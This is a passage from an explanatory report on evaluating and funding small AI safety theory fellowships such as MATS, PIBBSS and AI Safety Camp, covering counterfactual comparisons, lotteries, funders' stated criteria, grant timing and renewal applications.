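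Kidd also argued that there isn't time, because he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, thinks every cohort matters, and notes that MATS's most important results take another 6 to 18 months to appear. This is a serious objection to an experiment that would make the next cohort worse, but a weak objection to checking what happened to people who applied in 2023, since those 18 months have already passed. Short timelines also make it worse to keep funding a program that doesn't work.

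Another commenter, who likened the programs to global health projects, supported comparing fellows with rejected applicants but distrusted retrospective studies. A program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering, or try several definitions of "near miss" until one gave a flattering result. Publishing the analysis plan first makes both harder, especially if someone outside the program holds the list of applicants.

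### Should programs choose some fellows by lottery?

The same commenter suggested that MATS choose among its best applicants at random for one round. The two groups would then be alike on average, even in ways that application forms don't record. The commenter admitted that this would be harsh on people at a critical point in their careers, since even the best applicant could lose a place to bad luck. Someone else replied that a noisy ranking already involves a lot of luck. If the program explained the rules in advance, applicants would know what they were agreeing to, and those not chosen could receive a certificate showing that they had qualified.

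A program can avoid the worst unfairness by using the lottery only where it can't tell which applicants are stronger. The example program could admit its six strongest applicants outright and draw the other four fellows from the next eight. If the ranking among those eight is guesswork, the cohort will be about as good as it would have been without the lottery. Traag and colleagues suggest something similar for research grants, partly because losing a lottery may damage a person's reputation less.

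For a program this small, though, the lottery would provide very little evidence. Each round would produce four winners and four losers, so it would take 25 rounds to reach 97 in each group. A lottery removes the bias that comes from choosing better applicants, but the sample would still be too small, so it makes sense for a theory program only as part of a larger study.

### What a program with 10 fellows can do

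The most direct solution is to pool data across programs. At least 112 people have gone through the four theory programs: 73 from PIBBSS, 30 from AFFINE, five from Refine and four from Dovetail's first cohort. That is just over the 97 needed to detect a 20-point difference, so the evaluator would have to include nearly everyone, not just those near a cutoff, and find as many near-miss applicants. AFFINE's participants also finished too recently for an 18-month check. Adding larger programs would increase the sample, but most of their fellows do experimental work. Thomas-Walters accepts that a pooled result can't show how well any one program works.

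Programs can pool data without handing over their applicants' files. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes a portal through which research funders could share and analyse their data confidentially. In the study by Traag and colleagues, which RoRI organised, each funder ran the same script on its own applicants' publication records and shared only averages and totals. Small alignment programs could share such figures in a spreadsheet, provided they agreed on what counts as a near miss and as theoretical research. Kairos, one of the audited organisations, is building a database of participants and applicants who consent to sharing their information.

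A program that works alone can collect the same data for every cohort and report the running total. It should keep the definitions fixed even if the curriculum changes, and record when it does. It can also compare each group's outcomes with the forecasts on the application form. In the earlier example, the forecasts implied that five of the 10 fellows would be in the field without the program, and six ended up in the field. Suppose the near-miss applicants' forecasts added up to 4.5 and four of them ended up in the field. The fellows exceeded their forecasts by one person and the near-miss applicants fell short by half a person, so the estimated effect is 1.5 people instead of two. This corrects for some of the difference between the groups, but the uncertainty remains large.

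A detailed case history can show what a program contributed to a result, which a comparison of 10 people cannot. For Cifuentes's theorem, an evaluator could read his application to Dovetail, his early notes and his messages with Altair and Harwood. If the application already outlined the proof, Dovetail mainly provided time and money, but it contributed more if the idea for handling random policies came up in a meeting. The evaluator should also ask what Cifuentes would have worked on otherwise and whether another group had offered him a place. Several researchers were extending the same theorem, so someone else might soon have found the result.

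Case histories are persuasive, so the evaluator should choose them fairly. The example program could examine its most successful fellow, its least successful fellow, two fellows chosen at random, and the near-miss applicant who has done best since. Almost any career can be explained afterward as a result of the program, so before examining each person's history, the evaluator should write down what they would expect to find if the program had made no difference. For example, a fellow might already have arranged a similar project elsewhere.

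The organisers can state their expectations before the cohort starts, then calculate how far the results should change them. Suppose they expect the program to raise the share of participants who go on to work in the field by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15. If six of 10 fellows and four of 10 narrowly rejected applicants are later working in the field, the estimate should rise only to about 13 points, with a standard deviation of 12. If five cohorts averaged the same 20-point difference, the estimate would rise to 17 points and the standard deviation would fall to about 8.

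The same approach works for rare successes. Suppose Refine's organiser initially thought it equally likely that each participant had a 5% or a 20% chance of founding a new agenda. None of the five did, which lowers the probability of the 20% rate from 50% to 30%. A second cohort of five with no new agenda would lower it to 15%, and one with exactly one new agenda would raise it to 46%. A sceptic who initially gave the 20% rate a 10% probability would be at about 4% after the first cohort, so the organisers and their critics should each write down a starting figure before seeing the results.

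## What funders say they look for and what they fund

The example program might need several cohorts to show that it works, but its organisers need money for the second cohort within months of finishing the first, so funders must decide with less evidence than an evaluator would like. Most funders publish a few general criteria and seldom explain individual decisions. Theory programs lost a funder in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Refine and Dovetail's first cohort, closed.

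### Where a theory program can apply

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded BlueDot's courses, MATS and ML4Good. Its current call for such programs, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, also covers new programs in technical alignment, though the funder thinks other subjects, such as information security, may be more neglected. The call is for training people rather than for research, so Coefficient Giving is unlikely to pay for a university lab's general research but might pay for a fellowship the lab hosts.

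The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead pays for research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. Staff judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Shortlisted applicants then improved their theory of change, plan and budget with AISI's help before expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals. Theorists did well in this round, which funded work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. But a fellowship that hasn't chosen its fellows can't describe the research they will do, so it may make more sense for a fellow to apply with a specific problem after the fellowship.

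EA Funds, a grantmaking group at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. Its page *Transformative AI Fund* lists training for researchers among the things the fund supports, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The example program's $300,000 is twice that maximum and nearly a third of the roughly $1 million the fund started with, so its organisers would do better to ask for the costs of five fellows. EA Funds argued in the launch announcement that the field already has many ways of developing people and far fewer ways of starting organisations, so the organisers would also have to overcome a preference for new organisations.

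Some of the old fund's managers still make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its managers look at track record but are open to newcomers who show other signs of promise. They will also fund some projects whose path to impact is vague or indirect, which should help theorists.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. It appoints a panel of "recommenders" for each round. Each recommender states how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allocating money (SFF, 2023). SFF warns applicants that a program that impressed one panel may not impress the next, because the panel changes, and it requires a new application for each round.

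Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, uses a similar method with more funders. It has also imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and from Manifund, a site where projects ask for money publicly. Funders can rely on evaluators they trust, and those who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder with $10 million to give thinks the example program deserves up to $100,000, while another with $2 million would pay the full $300,000. They split the first $100,000 five to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $200,000.

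Nobody on the platform can veto a grant, so a program needs only one funder who is convinced by agent foundations. This suits a field where half the experts may think the research direction is useless. The first evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who know the subject well but may not like this particular program.

### The stated criteria side by side

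Coefficient Giving's most explicit published criteria are in its *RFP on Effective Careers*, a call for proposals that closed in April 2026. The call covered organisations that help people into high-impact careers of any kind, rather than alignment training in particular, and came from a team that mainly works outside AI. It still shows how the funder assesses programs that aim to change careers.

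The table lists what each funder publicly says it considers. "No" means only that the funder doesn't name the item. A grantmaker may still ask about it in a call.

| Funder | People | Track record | Theory of change | Outputs | Placements | What would happen anyway | Cost | After the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI training | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No reporting rules listed |
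| Coefficient Giving, careers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not renewable by default |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | New application for each round |
| Transformative AI Fund | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Tracks outcomes; plans quarterly public reports |
| ARM Fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No reporting rules listed |
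| Lightcone Commons | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No reporting rules listed |
| UK Alignment Project | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No reporting rules listed |

None of these funders lists counterfactual impact as a separate criterion. Coefficient Giving's careers team forecasts each applicant's impact, which requires some assumption about what would happen anyway, so its entry in the table is "partly". The ARM Fund asks what additional money would achieve, which is a different question from where the fellows would have ended up without the program.

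These lists also don't show how funders weigh the criteria, so the organisers of a program with an excellent theory of change but no track record would have to guess whether to apply.

### What funders have said about actual decisions

Funders publish amounts more often than reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists how much each group of recommenders allocated to each organisation. Open Philanthropy told applicants that its investigators write up the case for a grant so that staff can discuss it internally. Coefficient Giving's careers team gave rejected applicants no individual feedback, and evaluators on Lightcone Commons decide who may read their assessments. Outsiders can therefore see that the Long-Term Future Fund gave Dovetail $60,000, but usually can't see what a funder expected from a theory program or whether the funder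 was satisfied.

AISI comes closer to giving reasons in its descriptions of three funded projects. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether developers can use its predictability to steer training towards safer results. All three descriptions connect an abstract idea to something a developer or policymaker could do with it, which fits the actionability criterion. But AISI chose the three to illustrate the range of projects, so they don't show how reviewers treated proposals without an obvious use.

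Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the team running the round received 474 applications and granted about $13.1 million to 28 organisations, with other teams expected to fund up to 16 more. The most common grants went to career-advising and fellowship programs, which the team judged by high-impact career changes per dollar of budget. By that measure, the example program spends $50,000 per AI safety placement, or $150,000 per theorist. If a funder counted only theorists for this program but every placement for an equally effective engineering program, the engineering program would look three times as good.

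The team also saw "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and, as of August 2026, was still considering a project to set clearer standards. A shared standard would help small programs. Open Philanthropy had similarly noticed, after an earlier call for organisations that encourage charitable giving, that applicants estimated counterfactual impact in many different ways.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers relied more openly on personal judgement. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head explains that it preferred grantmakers who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. He argues that full-time grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply unless they have years of experience in it, so they find it hard to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. Conceptual research often fits that description.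 The new fund has a full-time team, which should make it faster, but if he is right, theory programs will have to explain their work to that team more carefully.

A refusal may also depend as much on the funding available that year as on the program. The Long-Term Future Fund told applicants to its early 2025 round that there were many more good projects than before and less flexible money for many of them, and that it would reconsider its bar for funding. By the summer of 2026, EA Funds expected so much new money that it worried about a shortage of organisations to spend it.

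### AI Safety Camp's appeal for money

Funders turned down AI Safety Camp even though it had an outside assessment and a very low cost. In the winter of 2023–24, its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran short of money and appealed to individual donors, partly through Manifund. They cited Arb Research's estimate that the Camp cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The figure was preliminary, since Arb had yet to deliver a second report with interviews of the Camp's most successful alumni.

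One commenter on the appeal thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had refused for a good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the Camp. The commenter had heard from colleagues that the Camp used to be good, but knew of no reason to think it still was. Critics also pointed out that the list of papers was short, that participants and project leaders were less experienced than those at MATS, and that the Camp had commissioned the assessment.

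Another criticism concerned Ellen's judgement. He believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and had promoted work that argued for this view. Another researcher dismissed that work as crankery. Ellen called the dismissal somewhat hyperbolic and noted that the work's author had received $170,000 from the SFF. Linsefors, who thinks alignment is probably possible, said that she and Ellen selected projects separately and that she selected most of them. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change and a limited risk of harm, because she thought the solution might be something nobody had considered.

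The organisers' main defence was that critics were wrong to compare the Camp with MATS. MATS looks for the best people and pairs them with scarce, well-known mentors. The Camp accepts less experienced people part-time and online, and lets little-known researchers lead projects. Linsefors pointed out that some participants later got into MATS, so the Camp had found people whom MATS didn't yet recognise. A former participant who had also been to MATS found the Camp less useful but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. If that guess is right, the Camp would do five times as much good per dollar as MATS even if it did only a tenth as much good in total.

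Lucius Bushnaq gave the Camp €5,000 because he thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without it. He also wrote that he wasn't impressed by funders' competence, so their refusal was weak evidence against a project. Ellen later found six alumni at Apollo Research, including both of its founders. Funders may have known about these successes and still doubted that later camps were as good. An assessment of the latest round by someone outside the Camp could have tested the critics' doubts about current quality, and would have been more useful to a donor than the cost figure or the testimonials.

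In a 2026 audit, Thomas-Walters reports that the Camp has never held a grant from a major funder. That claim remains unconfirmed, partly because it depends on who counts as major and partly because grant databases can list money under an organiser's name instead of a program's. Grants are also easy to miss. The organisers' own list of grants to alumni projects omitted $125,000 that Bushnaq's team received from the Long-Term Future Fund for work begun at the Camp, though this doesn't contradict the audit because the money went to alumni. Searching the databases of the Long-Term Future Fund and the SFF for both the Camp and its organisers would be a useful check before repeating the claim.

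According to the audit, the Camp was still running in 2026 on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The organisers had proposed the same range in 2024, so it may describe what they wanted rather than what they raised. By contrast, Thomas-Walters notes that Kairos, which also runs training programs, had just raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. Better published evidence evidently doesn't guarantee more money, though Kairos's funders may have had private evidence that is difficult for anyone else to judge.

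### Should funders publish their own evaluations?

Coefficient Giving has made an unpublished study of MATS, and Ryan Kidd expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees. If so, the big programs have been checked more carefully than the public record shows. Small programs probably receive less scrutiny, since Open Philanthropy told applicants that it investigates larger grants in more depth.

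A commenter who works with Manifund would like Coefficient Giving to publish at least its estimates for grants above $10 million, because its staff have already done the work. Others argued that publication would help applicants choose a program, let smaller donors use the results and let people find mistakes. One commenter added that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring what a program caused. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, relies on specialist studies to learn whether a treatment works. A funder's internal report might be excellent for choosing grants and still lack a comparison group.

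Kidd replied that few people have the knowledge to evaluate AI safety programs well. Researchers disagree about whether some well-known alignment methods have made things better or worse, so an outsider who counts jobs and citations could reach a confident but wrong conclusion. Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who could do better. That is a reason to have its staff do the evaluation, but not a reason to keep the result private. Kidd supports an independent evaluator for AI safety and says he would fund one if he had no conflict of interest.

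Other arguments for secrecy are stronger. One commenter suggested that publishing how a funder decides could corrupt the process, presumably because applicants would learn what to imitate. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi says the SFF is unusually good at stopping people from gaming its process and shutting out those who try. A detailed evaluation probably also contains frank opinions about individual mentors and fellows, whom readers could easily identify in a small program.

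Coefficient Giving could avoid most of these problems by publishing the outcome measures, the number of people traced, the method for estimating what would have happened anyway, and the final estimate with its range. It could leave out the threshold for a grant and comments on individuals. A study of MATS published this way would give theory programs a template, though they couldn't use its numbers.

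Some of the newer funders plan to be more open. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with examples of what it funded and why, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 in which applications would be mostly public, so readers can at least compare the winning applications with the others.

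### How the timing of grants affects theory programs

Suppose the example program has enough money for one cohort, and its organisers want the next to begin a year after the first. The first cohort finishes in month 6, and the judges complete the early check in month 7. How early the organisers must apply depends on the funder.

Coefficient Giving makes most decisions within three months, so the organisers should apply by month 9. Lightcone Commons closes applications two months before it announces recommendations, and funders then have two months to pay, so month 8 is the latest safe date. A full SFF round takes six to eight months, so the organisers would have to apply between months 4 and 6, before the first cohort has finished. The SFF's faster "speculation grants" might cover the gap, since most recipients get them within a month of approval.

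By those dates, the organisers can show posts, perhaps a preprint, and any jobs fellows have accepted. They can include the early check in an application to Coefficient Giving or Lightcone Commons, but probably not in one to the SFF. The 18-month follow-up will still be far away, and the final check is in month 30.

The organisers can improve the results they show funders without training better theorists. They could admit people who have nearly finished a paper, steer fellows towards theorems that are easy to extend, or prefer applicants who already have job offers. An organiser who expects the program to close unless it produces a paper by month 8 may make these choices because they sincerely think a paper is what the fellows need most. AFFINE's organisers also worry about these incentives. Barnes, a grantmaker who has listed common mistakes in applications, warns applicants against optimising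 for the chance of a grant instead of for impact, but admits that this is tricky when they can't have any impact without the grant.

Grantmakers respond to constraints too. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing head noticed that legal and reputational risks to the Centre for Effective Altruism had gradually changed which grants he was willing to consider. If this happened to a grantmaker, it probably also happens to people who depend on grants. Nobody in these accounts has measured the effect on theory programs, so we can only guess at its size.

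After a year, funders can't easily tell a program that is making slow progress on theory from one that is making none. Suppose a good program has a 5% chance of producing a result that other theorists use within a year, and a useless one has a 1% chance. If a funder sees no such result, the odds that the program is good fall by only 4% (0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96). If the chances over five annual cohorts are 60% and 5%, seeing no such result in that time cuts the odds by more than half (0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42), but by then the funder has spent $1.5 million.

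EA Funds accepts that most of its early-stage grants will achieve little, and that a few great successes have to justify the rest. The ARM Fund takes a similar view, comparing its approach to venture capital. This makes both funders more patient with failure, but they still need some way to decide which unsuccessful programs deserve a second grant. An investor can see whether a start-up has customers, but one grantmaker, commenting on the LinkedIn dataset of alumni, said they found fellowship programs puzzling to evaluate.

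Earlier signs of progress help funders more than patience alone. If a program that teaches well passes the example program's early check 80% of the time, and one that teaches nothing passes about 5% of the time, then a pass multiplies the odds that the program teaches well by about 16. A failure cuts them to about a fifth. The funder gets the result a month after the cohort ends. It still doesn't know whether the fellows will produce good theory, but it can stop funding a program that doesn't even teach them to understand the problem.

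### A renewal application for the example program

The organisers can write most of the application once and adapt it to each funder. If they apply in month 8 or 9, it should contain:

- The success criterion they published before the first cohort, the result of the early check, and the date of the final check. If the program missed the threshold, they should explain what they have changed.
- A row for each of the 10 fellows, including any who left, with their work before the program, their current work and their own forecast of what they would have done without it. Fellows should agree to this, and the organisers should send it privately.
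- Three pieces of work, chosen before anyone knew how readers would react, with the recording sheet for each and the separate verdicts of sympathetic and sceptical judges.
- The mentors' written forecasts of how many fellows will pass the final check, which the funder can later compare with the result.
- The full cost, including an estimate of mentors' unpaid time.
- What the program would do with less money. With $150,000, for example, it could take five fellows, which would fit the Transformative AI Fund's usual range.
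- The argument for funding theory at all, along with the best objection to it and the result that would persuade the organisers to stop.
- Two references from people who don't work for the program, at least one of whom doubts its approach. Barnes notes that grantmakers often contact references and find claims hard to verify without them.

Programs should also ask funders to pay for the evaluation. Coefficient Giving's careers round included a grant to the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in governments, to measure its long-term effects on careers and institutions. The example program's two rounds of expert judging would cost about $30,000.

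The organisers would also do better to ask for two years of funding instead of one, which Coefficient Giving's call for AI training programs allows. They would request $630,000, with $300,000 for each of two cohorts and $30,000 for the judges. To reduce the funder's risk, the second cohort's money could be released only if the first cohort passed its early check. A one-year grant starting in month 12 would run out in month 24, six months before anyone knew how many of the first fellows had become theorists. A two-year grant would last until month 36, so the organisers could include that result in their next application to Coefficient Giving, due by month 33.
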